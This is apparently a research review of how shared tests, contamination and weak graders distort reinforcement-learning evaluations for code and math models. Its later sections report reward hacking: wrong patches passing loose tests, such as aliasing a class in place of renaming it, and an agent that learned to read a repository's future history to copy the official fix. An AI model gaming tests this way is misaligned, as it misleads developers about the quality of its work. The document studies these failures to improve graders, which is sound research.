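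The auditor can limit the possible distortion before training starts. Let $u$ be the share of programs that pass all the fresh tests but fail a shared one. The full score is the fresh score minus $u$, so

$$G_{\text{full}} = G_{\text{fresh}} + u_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{after}}$$

Because $u_{\text{after}}$ can't be negative, overlap can add at most $u_{\text{before}}$ to the gain. In the example, $u_{\text{before}}$ is 10 points and $u_{\text{after}}$ is zero, so overlap adds the full 10 points. If only 0.2% of the starting policy's programs fall into this group, overlap can add at most 0.2 points.

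This formula doesn't depend on the number of shared tests. One shared test among 100 can add 10 points if ten programs fail only that test, although its weight under fraction scoring would be just 1%. Twenty shared tests add nothing if every program that passes the fresh tests already passes the shared ones.

### How overlap can reverse a ranking

A developer comparing two graders cares more about which policy ranks higher than about the size of each gain. An audit suite that shares tests with only one of the graders can distort that ranking, whereas overlap that inflated both gains equally would leave it unchanged.

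In the table below, 30% of the audit tests also appear in the loose training suite and none appear in the strict one. The scores are invented pass rates under fraction scoring.

| Policy | Tests shared with the loose suite | Fresh tests | Full audit suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| Trained on the loose suite | 70 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Trained on the strict suite | 58 | 48 | 51 |

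The policy trained with the loose grader leads by 1.5 points on the full suite, even though it trails by 3 on the fresh tests, because it leads by 12 on the shared ones. If $w$ is the fraction of audit tests that are shared, its overall lead is $12w - 3(1-w) = 15w - 3$, so it comes out ahead whenever more than 20% of the tests are shared. Under all-tests scoring there is no such threshold, and one shared test can be enough to put it ahead.

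Zhang's study would have had an extreme form of this problem if it had compared the two arms on their training tasks. The audit would then have consisted entirely of tests that one arm had been rewarded for passing, while few of those tests' inputs had appeared in the other arm's training.

### When a grader's error rate is zero by construction

Overlap can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. In two limiting cases, one of its measured error rates must be zero, whatever programs it grades. Both results assume that a program must pass every test in a suite to be accepted, that shared inputs have the same expected outputs, and that the audit suite's verdict counts as the truth.

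If every audit test is also in the training suite, any program the grader accepts has passed every training test and therefore passes the audit too, so the measured false-positive rate is zero. For task 11, an audit consisting of the "hello" and "PHP" tests would find no false positives among programs that pass the three original tests, even though a program that deletes every occurrence of the character passes all three.

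If every training test is also in the audit suite, any program that passes the audit also passes all the training tests, so the grader accepts it. The grader's measured false-negative rate is therefore zero, even if a training test has the wrong expected output. A correct program fails that test in both suites, so the audit labels the program wrong and counts the grader's rejection as correct.

If the two suites are identical, both rates are zero and the grader gets a perfect J of 1. (The audit must accept some programs and reject others, or one of the rates is undefined.)

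EvalPlus's official MBPP score combines the original and extra tests, so an audit based on it would contain all the training tests if either set were used for training. Under this audit, either set would have a measured false-negative rate of zero as a grader.

Zhang's records contain grader errors that such an audit would hide. Of the 70,431 answers rewarded by the extra tests, 987 failed the originals. If the extra tests alone are the audit, these 987 are false negatives of the original suite, whose false-negative rate on this pool is 1.4%. If the audit combines both sets, the same programs and tests give a false-negative rate of zero, and the 987 answers become false positives of the extra tests.

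Someone has to look at the tests to find out which label is right. The 987 answers come from 21 training runs and contain 853 distinct programs, but they involve only 25 tasks, so checking those tasks' original tests would be much quicker than reading all the programs.

### Error rates when only some tests are shared

Most suites overlap only partly, and the distortion is then harder to notice. Suppose a grader judges 100 programs, and an auditor calculates its error rates once with the fresh tests and once with the full audit suite:

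| | Fresh tests only | Full audit suite |
|---|---|---|
| Programs labeled correct | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, rejected by the grader | 15 | 5 |
| Programs labeled wrong | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, accepted by the grader | 20 | 20 |
| False-negative rate | 25% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 40% |
| J | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The whole difference comes from ten programs that pass the fresh tests but fail a shared test, so the grader rejects them. These rejections count as false negatives when the audit uses only the fresh tests, but as correct when it uses the full suite.

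The grader has 20 false positives whether or not the audit suite includes the shared tests, because every program it accepts has already passed them. Including them still lowers the false-positive rate, because more programs are then labeled as wrong and the grader accepts none of the additional ones.

Whether the fresh tests give the better estimate depends on whether the shared tests are sound. If they are, the ten programs are wrong, excluding the shared tests discards valid evidence, and the J of 0.50 is closer to the truth. If one of the shared tests has a wrong expected output, some of the ten programs may be correct, and the true J may be closer to 0.25. The auditor should report both figures and check the shared tests that these programs fail.

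### Shared inputs on held-out tasks

Overlap distorts a policy's gain only if training rewarded the policy for passing the shared tests, so it has little effect on gains measured on held-out tasks such as those in Zhang's experiment.

Zhang also checked how much the choice of tests affects the comparison between arms. For two of the three model families, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, they rescored the held-out programs and required them to pass the original tests as well as the extra ones. Zhang could not do this for Qwen because the results for individual programs were no longer available.

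The stricter rule lowered each arm's pass rate by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but the arm-to-arm difference was at most 0.102 points. No comparison moved across the 1.5-point margin for a harmful loss. Llama's two MBPP comparisons were outside the margin under both rules because its results varied more. Zhang had committed to publishing this check before seeing the outcome.

The check adds tests instead of removing shared ones, so it doesn't directly measure overlap. It is still informative, because if training on original MBPP tests had taught one arm to pass tests of that kind, adding the original tests should have noticeably favored that arm.

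Held-out tasks don't remove the distortion in a grader's error rates. The two proofs above involve only the tests and the programs, so they also apply to tasks that no policy trained on. An auditor who uses held-out tasks to compare graders still has to check whether each grader's tests are also in the audit suite.

### Training on the audit questions themselves

With tasks, as with tests, an auditor can ask how much a policy gains from having trained on the very questions in the audit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured this directly. They trained one policy on a benchmark's training questions and another, which they call the oracle, on its test questions, and then scored both on the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's advantage as a share of its own score:

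$$\mathrm{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO training. MATH and DeepScaler contain competition problems, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and HeadQA has questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on 10% of training questions | Trained on all training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
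|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions raised scores by at most 0.4 points here, and by at most about 0.9 points for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. The difference stayed below 2% with another training algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on three other sets of reasoning questions.

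Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer separate generalization from pattern matching, because a policy that has never seen the test questions does as well as one that has practiced on them. But the OPG alone doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if the policies had learned something general and practice on particular questions added little. In that case, a few overlapping questions would be harmless.

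In the HeadQA row, training on a tenth of the questions produced almost 21 of the 23 points gained, so the policy could learn most of what it did from a small sample. Much of the gain may therefore have a more ordinary explanation, such as the policy learning how to present an answer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. The gaps were much larger with fine-tuning, up to 36%. However, in seven of the eight comparisons, even fine-tuning on the test questions did not raise the model's score. On MATH, the 7B model fell from 68.8 to 64.2 after fine-tuning on the test set and to 42.0 after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions. These gaps may reflect how badly the fine-tuning damaged the model more than how well it generalized.

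*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports the finding that practice on particular questions adds little. In its experiment, models were trained with reinforcement learning on a random half of MATH-500's questions, without the answers, and scored almost the same on the other half.

Overlap can still affect scores on hard questions when the average shows little difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sorted MATH questions into five levels of difficulty, trained a separate policy on each level, and tested every policy on all five sets of training questions. The 7B policies' averages were between 78.6% and 80.1%, but on the hardest questions, the policy trained on them scored 64.0%, about 9 points above the average of the other four. On the easiest questions, the policy trained on them led by under 3 points.

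This lead combines the benefit of training on hard questions in general with the benefit of training on those particular questions. A further experiment tested policies on new questions. On the hardest of these, training on hard questions gave the 7B model a lead of only about 2 points over the other policies' average, but gave the 3B model a lead of 7.5 points. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per level, and the researchers chose each policy's checkpoint by its score on this same test, so the results are too uncertain to separate the two benefits.

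None of these experiments involved code. To find out whether training on the audit tasks matters for programming, a developer would have to train an oracle policy on those tasks and score it with fresh tests.

### Held-out tasks that resemble the training tasks

A held-out task can be new to the policy and still be very similar to the tasks it was trained on. To measure the effect of similarity, Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected 44,785 problems and used a language model to represent each one as a point in space, with similar problems close together. They trained policies on 2,000 problems from the center of one cluster. They then divided the remaining problems into five groups by distance from the training set and tested the policies on 80 problems from each group.

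| Change from the untrained model, in points | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

None of the test problems were in the training set, yet an auditor would report a gain of 7.25 points for the 7B model using the closest group and a loss using the farthest. Each group has 80 problems, so one problem is worth 1.25 points and the losses could be chance, but the steady decline in both models is more convincing than any single figure.

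The formula for shared tests also applies to similar tasks. If 80% of an audit came from the closest group and 20% from the farthest, the 7B model's measured gain would be 5.3 points. With the proportions reversed, it would show a loss of about half a point. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own mixture of tasks. A random split of one dataset produces an audit that closely resembles the training set.

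### The dispute over random rewards

In a striking example of a distorted gain, the overlap occurred before reinforcement learning began. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards have a J of 0, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no improvement.

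The gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. With the same training, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with GRPO's clipping rule. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the probability stays within the rule's limits. Above the upper limit, the rule blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the probability tends to move back down. The reverse happens below the lower limit.

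A common setting lets a token's probability change by up to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 then has an upper limit of 1.02, which never restricts it because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and both can restrict it. Random rewards therefore tend to make the model's likely outputs even more likely. Shao and colleagues believe that this strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

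In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training strengthened memorized answers instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any question word for word, and Qwen correctly answered 2% of the incomplete questions.

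Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and validated it on 300. When rewarded for correct answers, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

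They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt format. The untrained model did much worse when the question was placed in Qwen's chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Much of the improvement during training only brought the model back to the level it had already reached without the template.

There is strong evidence that Qwen had been exposed to MATH-500, but weaker evidence that this exposure caused the gain, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They require long calculations with decimals, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close answers. A habit of reasoning in code might help less on these problems even if memorization had nothing to do with the original gain. The two explanations are partly compatible, since Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favors likely tokens and disagree mainly about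 what those tokens contained.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate an upper limit on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They find that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also report that random rewards produce gains in Llama and QwQ models, and say contamination alone can't explain these gains. Gupta and Joshi summarize this position as an appeal to the strength of the model.

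This seriously challenges the idea that only contaminated Qwen models benefit. But Chen, Li and colleagues also used MATH-500 as their main benchmark, so their results don't show that the gains would hold on new questions. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm, and who attributed the reported gains to the training setup and the evaluation.

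*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a later study of the models' internal workings, supports the contamination explanation. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with random rewards and finds signs that the training activated memorized answers to MATH-500. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, while LLaMA and OLMo do not. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The model was also no better at completing truncated questions from that benchmark.

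Gupta and Joshi (October 2026) still consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. But they find agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

Contamination can obscure differences between graders even when every arm starts from the same model and has the same exposure. On MATH-500, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, so the difference between a perfect grader and a useless one was only 7.7 points. Two graders of different quality would be hard to tell apart in that range. Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated benchmarks and several model families. A developer can also add a training arm with random rewards, since any gain that this arm shares with the others is not evidence for their graders.

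### Reporting shared, fresh and full scores

The remedy for shared tests is to report every policy's score on the shared tests, the fresh tests and the full suite side by side, as in the table for the ranking reversal. This takes almost no extra work if the auditor saves the result of every test for every program. It may be impossible if only the final verdicts were saved, as Zhang found when the Qwen results could not be rescored.

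Every policy must be scored on the same fresh tests. If an audit test occurs in any arm's training suite, the auditor should remove it from the fresh set for all arms. If the auditor removed only the tests in each arm's own training suite, the arms would be scored on different tests and their scores would no longer be comparable. A task with no fresh tests left must be removed from all three columns, and the report should give the number of such tasks.

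A larger gain on the shared tests doesn't prove that overlap caused it, because those tests may be easier to improve on. Gains in the other arm can help check this. In the ranking example, the policy trained on the loose suite gained 20 points on the shared tests and 5 on the fresh ones. The policy trained on the strict suite, which had never been rewarded for passing either set, gained 8 points on each. The shared tests were therefore no easier to improve on in general, so the first policy probably gained more on them because it was trained on them.

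Under all-tests scoring, the auditor should also report how many programs pass every fresh test but fail at least one shared test, before and after training. The change in that number accounts for the entire difference between the full gain and the fresh gain. If audit tasks overlap with training tasks, the auditor can use the same three columns, with whole tasks in place of tests.

When the full and fresh scores rank two policies differently, the fresh ranking is better evidence of what training achieved. The full suite is still the stricter check of any single program, because a program that fails a sound test is wrong even if the policy was trained against that test.

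## What training experiments show on a common measure

Weak tests distort measurements, but they don't necessarily produce worse policies. Rajan, whose audit found many weak suites among repository tasks, proposed checking this by training on repaired and unrepaired versions of the same tasks with equal computation. Zhang applied the proposal to MBPP, and two other groups have run related experiments on repository tasks. All three studies are preprints, and they disagree about how much improving the tests helps.

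### Original and extra tests on MBPP

In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open coding model, with either the original MBPP tests (the weak-test arm) or the extra tests (the strong-test arm) as the grader.

The weak-test arm collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On the 292 held-out tasks, where the extra tests graded both arms, the strong-test arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang calculated the upper bound on this lead in six ways, and the largest, 1.07 points, was within the margin of 1.5. Both arms improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

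False positives account for the whole difference in reward. Of all the programs that the weak-test arm wrote, 8.8% passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Without those, the two arms are almost level. (Zhang describes the 8.8% once as a share of all programs and once as a share of rewarded programs, but only the first reading fits the other figures.)

### Forecasting where false positives earn rewards

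Before training, Zhang measured each task's leakiness, the share of the starting model's accepted programs that the extra tests reject. Leakiness was a good predictor of false positives during training. Across 216 tasks, its rank correlation with the share of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80, where 1 means identical order, and allowing for task difficulty barely changed it (0.79). On the 77 training tasks that the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

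The forecast also worked for the two replication models, with correlations of 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama. A developer can therefore find the tasks that most need attention using 16 programs per task. Only 18 tasks produced about half of the main experiment's false positives, although the extra tests were at fault on some of them.

It is much less clear whether leakiness also predicts damage to the policy. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky, Zhang found that the strong-test arm led the weak-test arm by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. But five tasks supplied 60% of that lead, and without them the interval includes zero. With DeepSeek-Coder, the weak-test arm instead led by 1.39 points on the leaky tasks. Zhang split the held-out tasks this way after seeing the data and labels the finding exploratory.

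### How many rewarded false positives were really wrong

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones isn't necessarily wrong, because some of the extra tests are faulty. To find out whether such programs were wrong, Zhang first checked a sample of 24 false positives by hand, without knowing how the scoring program had classified them. Eight of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests, so Zhang discarded the check. A second sample also failed, when evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs classified as wrong.

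Zhang then classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main experiment, using written rules for individual tasks. A program counted as wrong unless one of four excuses applied:

- the extra tests reject correct code
- the test input breaks the task's own rules
- the program follows a different but defensible convention
- the program hit a time or memory limit

Under the first signed version of the rules, 68.84% of the false positives counted as wrong. Later versions excused more programs, and the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. Each added rule could only lower the figure, so it seems unlikely that Zhang adjusted the rules to exaggerate the problem. The 95% interval for the final figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false positives are concentrated on a few tasks, and the 2,821 programs therefore provide much less information than 2,821 separate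 tasks would.

The share of wrong programs also depends on how you average it. When each task counts equally, it is 81%, so most of the false positives on a typical leaky task were real mistakes. A few tasks with very many false positives pulled the overall share down to 48%. A developer who wants to know how much reward went to wrong code needs the 48% figure, while one deciding whether to look more closely at a flagged task should find the 81% figure more useful.

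The wrong share was 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder and 62.78% for Llama. The higher figure is weak evidence that Llama fared worse, because Zhang examined the Llama programs least thoroughly and 9.3% of the extracted code among Llama's failures wasn't valid Python. One person made all of these rulings. Zhang also reports that language models wrote and ran the analysis code and drafted the paper, and that the main figures were recalculated independently.

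If 48% of the false positives were wrong, confirmed mistakes made up only about 4% of the programs from the weak-test arm. That small share may be the simplest explanation for why the held-out scores hardly differ.

### Why the false positives did not multiply

False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Even a small share could have grown, because in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program earned a reward, every rewarded program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the extra tests reject.

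Zhang argues that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making and that training taught it no new ones. To check this, Zhang took 11 recurring errors and sampled new programs from the three untrained models. For 9 of the 11 errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in the untrained models' programs as in the trained models', counting only programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. The policy also didn't settle on a single wrong program that earned reward. In the task that kept producing the most false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for known exploits found none.

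In case 400 steps were too few for growth to appear, Zhang trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama in new runs of 800 steps, three per arm, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly strong, because Zhang would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were noisier, and Zhang would have had a 63% chance of missing a total rise of about four points.

Even in the 800-step runs, a rewarded mistake on one task could directly influence the policy only a handful of times. Zhang's totals imply 16 programs per step, or two groups of eight, so a run of 400 steps contains 800 groups. With 250 tasks, each task came up about three times in 400 steps and about six times in 800. Zhang's results are therefore little evidence of what happens when a developer returns to the same tasks for dozens of rounds.

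### Loose and strengthened tests on repository tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Arctic-SWE*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built EvalPlus.) They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, to fix issues in software repositories. The model works as an agent for up to 100 turns before the task's tests grade its patch.

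The starting set was 17,861 tasks whose tests had passed the standard check, which requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass on the gold patch. For each task, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, searched for wrong patches that a solver could plausibly write from the issue alone and ran them through the same grader that sets the reward. It flagged the tests on 5,351 tasks (30%) as too loose because such a patch earned the full reward.

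One of these issues is a request to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. A patch that adds the line `EnumType = EnumMeta` doesn't rename the class, but it passes all 20 tests meant to detect the fix. Another issue concerns a function for inverting black-and-white images. The only test that determines the reward calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

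The same model then strengthened the tests by tightening existing checks or adding new ones. Each change had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behavior. The gold patch still had to pass, and the original code still had to fail. This worked for 4,909 tasks, of which 4,889 were usable for training. Liu and colleagues trained one arm on these tasks with the original tests and the other with the strengthened tests.

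Both arms attempted 483 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. Liu and colleagues excluded the other 17 problems, mostly because the tests for them need internet access or don't run reliably. None of the training tasks in either arm came from the benchmark's 12 projects, so familiarity with a project's code can't explain the results.

The strengthened arm led at every checkpoint where both arms had a score. At step 200 it solved 59.1% of the problems, at least 3.6 points more than the other arm, which never exceeded 55.5% through step 350.

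The training records suggested the opposite. In this system, a task counts as mastered when all eight attempts in a group pass, and it is then removed from training. By step 250, the policy trained with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, and the policy trained with the strengthened tests had mastered 29.0%. Liu and colleagues first describe the gap as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery was false. In their appendix they are more careful, noting that the two policies had diverged by then, so the figures don't come from grading the same patches twice.

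Mastering more training tasks doesn't reliably predict either a higher or a lower benchmark score. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed their full review with training on 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed it. The model trained on the passing tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five matched checkpoints, and this time it also mastered more of its training tasks (35.3% against 23.8%).

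The paired result has some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues say that most of their comparisons use one run per arm, and they used SWE-bench Verified to choose checkpoints for their main models. In 114 of the 4,909 strengthened suites, the added tests never became part of the grader. After preparing the suites for training, they introduced a check that a strengthened suite rejects a specific shortcut, but they have run it on only 20 tasks.

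The rule for retiring mastered tasks may also have contributed to the gap. The arm with the original tests retired tasks faster, sometimes because wrong patches had passed. In another run with the same model, Liu and colleagues retested tasks that the policy had mastered by step 350, and its average reward on them fell from about 0.95 at that step to 0.85 at step 500. Looser tests might have hurt partly by removing useful tasks too early, so the gap could be smaller in a system that keeps every task.

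### When the tests reject correct fixes

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of grader error. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training, and found that false negatives were common. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every check in the tests that a fix should turn from fail to pass. If a check looked unfair, the models wrote a reasonable alternative fix and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected such a fix.

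One task is to make pandas warn users about an outdated form of input. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the developers chose. In one training group, all eight patches added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and earned a reward, while four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. The advantage therefore favored remembering or guessing the sentence over fixing the issue.

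Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the description, and removed those they couldn't repair. To check the models' judgments, two authors examined 45 of the disputed requirements without knowing the audit's verdicts. They agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the repository determined what the test required.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of four sets of 512 tasks. The first set contained original tasks, and the second contained audited tasks of matched difficulty. The third was the original set with easier tasks in place of those the starting model never solved, a common way of cleaning training data. The fourth was the audited set with new tests added to reduce false positives. The table gives average scores on 397 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from a newer version of SWE-bench Pro, neither of which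 shares a project with the training tasks.

| Training set | Training reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 52.1 | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 60.6 | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 57.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | – | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored higher than models trained on the original tasks, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Averaged over both benchmarks, each of the three audited runs improved more than each of the three original runs, which would have a 1 in 20 chance of happening if the two sets of tasks were equally good. Training on the third set of tasks produced the highest training reward of the three sets listed and the lowest score on SWE-bench Pro.

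Replacing the never-solved tasks did not help because most of the faulty ones were already harmless. The policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all 0. In the original set, these faulty tasks made up 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those with any difference in reward. Faulty tasks that the policy sometimes solves, like the pandas example, are more likely to cause the harm. They made up 19.5% of the groups the policy could learn from before the replacement and 19.9% after it.

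This comparison changes the tasks as well as the grader. The original and audited sets have only 314 tasks in common, and just 42 of the audited tasks have a repaired description, so the gain mostly reflects replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The two arms also peaked at different times. Zhang and colleagues used 100 separate problems to choose checkpoints, and picked steps 20 to 30 for the original arm and steps 60 to 70 for the audited arm. On those problems, the arms were close through step 40, and the audited arm was 5 points ahead at step 80.

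### Adding tests against false positives

The two audited sets contain the same 512 tasks and differ only in their tests, so comparing them isolates the effect of the grader. Zhang and colleagues estimated that at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if both language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behavior. They turned these scripts into 493 new tests for 143 tasks.

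Training reward on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, which could mean that the policy had become worse or that the grader had become stricter. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took patches from the arm without the new tests and regraded them with the new tests. The reward for those patches fell by about as much. The policy trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 points more often than the policy trained without them in one pair of runs and 1.8 points more often in another, so 80 steps of training had taught it very little about avoiding the mistakes these tests catch.

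On the held-out benchmarks, the added tests changed the score by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, as Rajan found for SWE-bench Verified. If the policy had learned from the added tests to write fewer of the wrong patches that weak tests accept, the benchmarks could have missed the improvement. Zhang's held-out tests on MBPP are better suited to detecting such an improvement because they catch many of the wrong programs that the original tests accept.

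### Do the results really conflict?

The table shows the three comparisons in which only the tests changed. The rows for attempts and for the share of changed tasks are calculated from the studies' settings, and the Arctic-SWE figure assumes its usual batch of 128 attempts per step.

| | Zhang | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 1 to 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
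| Kind of task | Short function | Repository issue | Repository issue |
| Share of training tasks with known weak tests that changed | 31% | 100% | 28% |
| Attempts per task | About 26 | About 5 by step 200 | About 20 |
| Runs per arm | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Held-out lead of the stronger tests | 0.2 points | At least 3.6 points at step 200 | −0.1 and 1.1 points |

The share of weak tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks they had already found too loose, whereas the other two studies mixed weak tasks with sounder ones. If the benefit of better tests grows in proportion to the share of weak tasks, the 3.6-point lead in Arctic-SWE corresponds to a lead of about 1.0 point in the SWE-Gym experiment and 1.1 on MBPP. The SWE-Gym results are compatible with this estimate, but the MBPP result probably isn't, since its upper bound is 0.75. Something else must differ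 in the MBPP experiment unless the Arctic-SWE lead is partly luck.

The 3.6-point lead could well be due to chance. In the SWE-Gym study, the three runs on original tasks had a standard deviation of 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. If single Arctic-SWE runs vary that much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a 3.6-point lead would not be unusual. The strengthened arm leads at every checkpoint, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the checkpoints in an arm come from the same run. Zhang and colleagues also note that Arctic-SWE used one run per arm when they compare their findings with it.

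Their own null result is weak for the same reason. By a standard calculation, their three runs per arm cannot rule out a benefit of almost 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and several points on SWE-bench Pro. Only Zhang's main experiment had enough runs, and little enough variation between them, to rule out a moderate benefit.

Model size doesn't explain the results well. The 4-billion-parameter model gained most from better tests, but the 9-billion-parameter model should have gained most if larger models were better at finding and exploiting weak tests. Task length can't explain why two studies of repository tasks differ, but it could explain why both differ from the MBPP results. A patch to a large project can be wrong in more ways than a ten-line function, and Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps between visible and held-out scores for larger programs.

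The length of training is also hard to compare. Zhang's runs had the most steps, but each step included only 16 programs. By step 200, the Arctic-SWE arms had the fewest attempts per task and the largest difference, so many repetitions of the same task did not cause that difference.

### Random errors, repeated errors and exploits that work everywhere

Experiments with artificial grader errors suggest that the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Zhang reports that Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed verdicts at random, drawing new errors each time training returned to a task, and found little harm with up to 15% of verdicts wrong, because such errors average out. Plesner and colleagues themselves warn that real graders have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

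In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic grading errors in arithmetic tasks. As Zhang and colleagues summarize the results, false negatives mainly slowed learning, while false positives could stop it early or make performance collapse. They add that the damage depended on which wrong answers the grader accepted and could not be predicted from the overall error rate.

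MBPP's weak tests also make repeated errors, yet training did not collapse. Rad and colleagues' theory offers one reason, predicting that wrong programs die out when J is above 0. If the extra tests count as the truth, the original tests in the weak-test arm accepted about 18% of the wrong programs and nearly all of the correct ones, for a J of about 0.8. Wrong programs declined slightly with DeepSeek-Coder but held steady with the other two models, so it is safer to say that the theory correctly predicted no growth. An average J also obscures the worst tasks, where the tests accept almost everything the policy writes.

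A second reason is that each of MBPP's errors helps on only one task, so a policy has no general trick to learn. A policy can learn an exploit that works on every task, as Liu and colleagues happened to observe. Many containers for repository tasks include the project's later history, which contains the official fix. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model, they hadn't removed this history, and the share of attempts in which the model looked beyond the starting version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking raised the average reward by 0.30.

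The models that learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* had also found a method that worked on every problem. By contrast, the loose tests in Arctic-SWE, like the MBPP tests, mostly accept mistakes specific to one issue. Still, a policy that habitually made the smallest change that removed the reported symptom could pass many of them. Liu and colleagues did not establish which shortcuts their policy used, so nobody knows whether such a habit caused the gap.

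Repeating the Arctic-SWE comparison with several runs per arm would show whether the gap is real. Varying the share of loose tasks would test the dilution explanation, and reading the policies' patches on held-out problems would show whether a common shortcut had spread. The held-out problems would need strengthened tests, from a different source than the training tests, so that a policy that writes fewer wrong patches scores higher.

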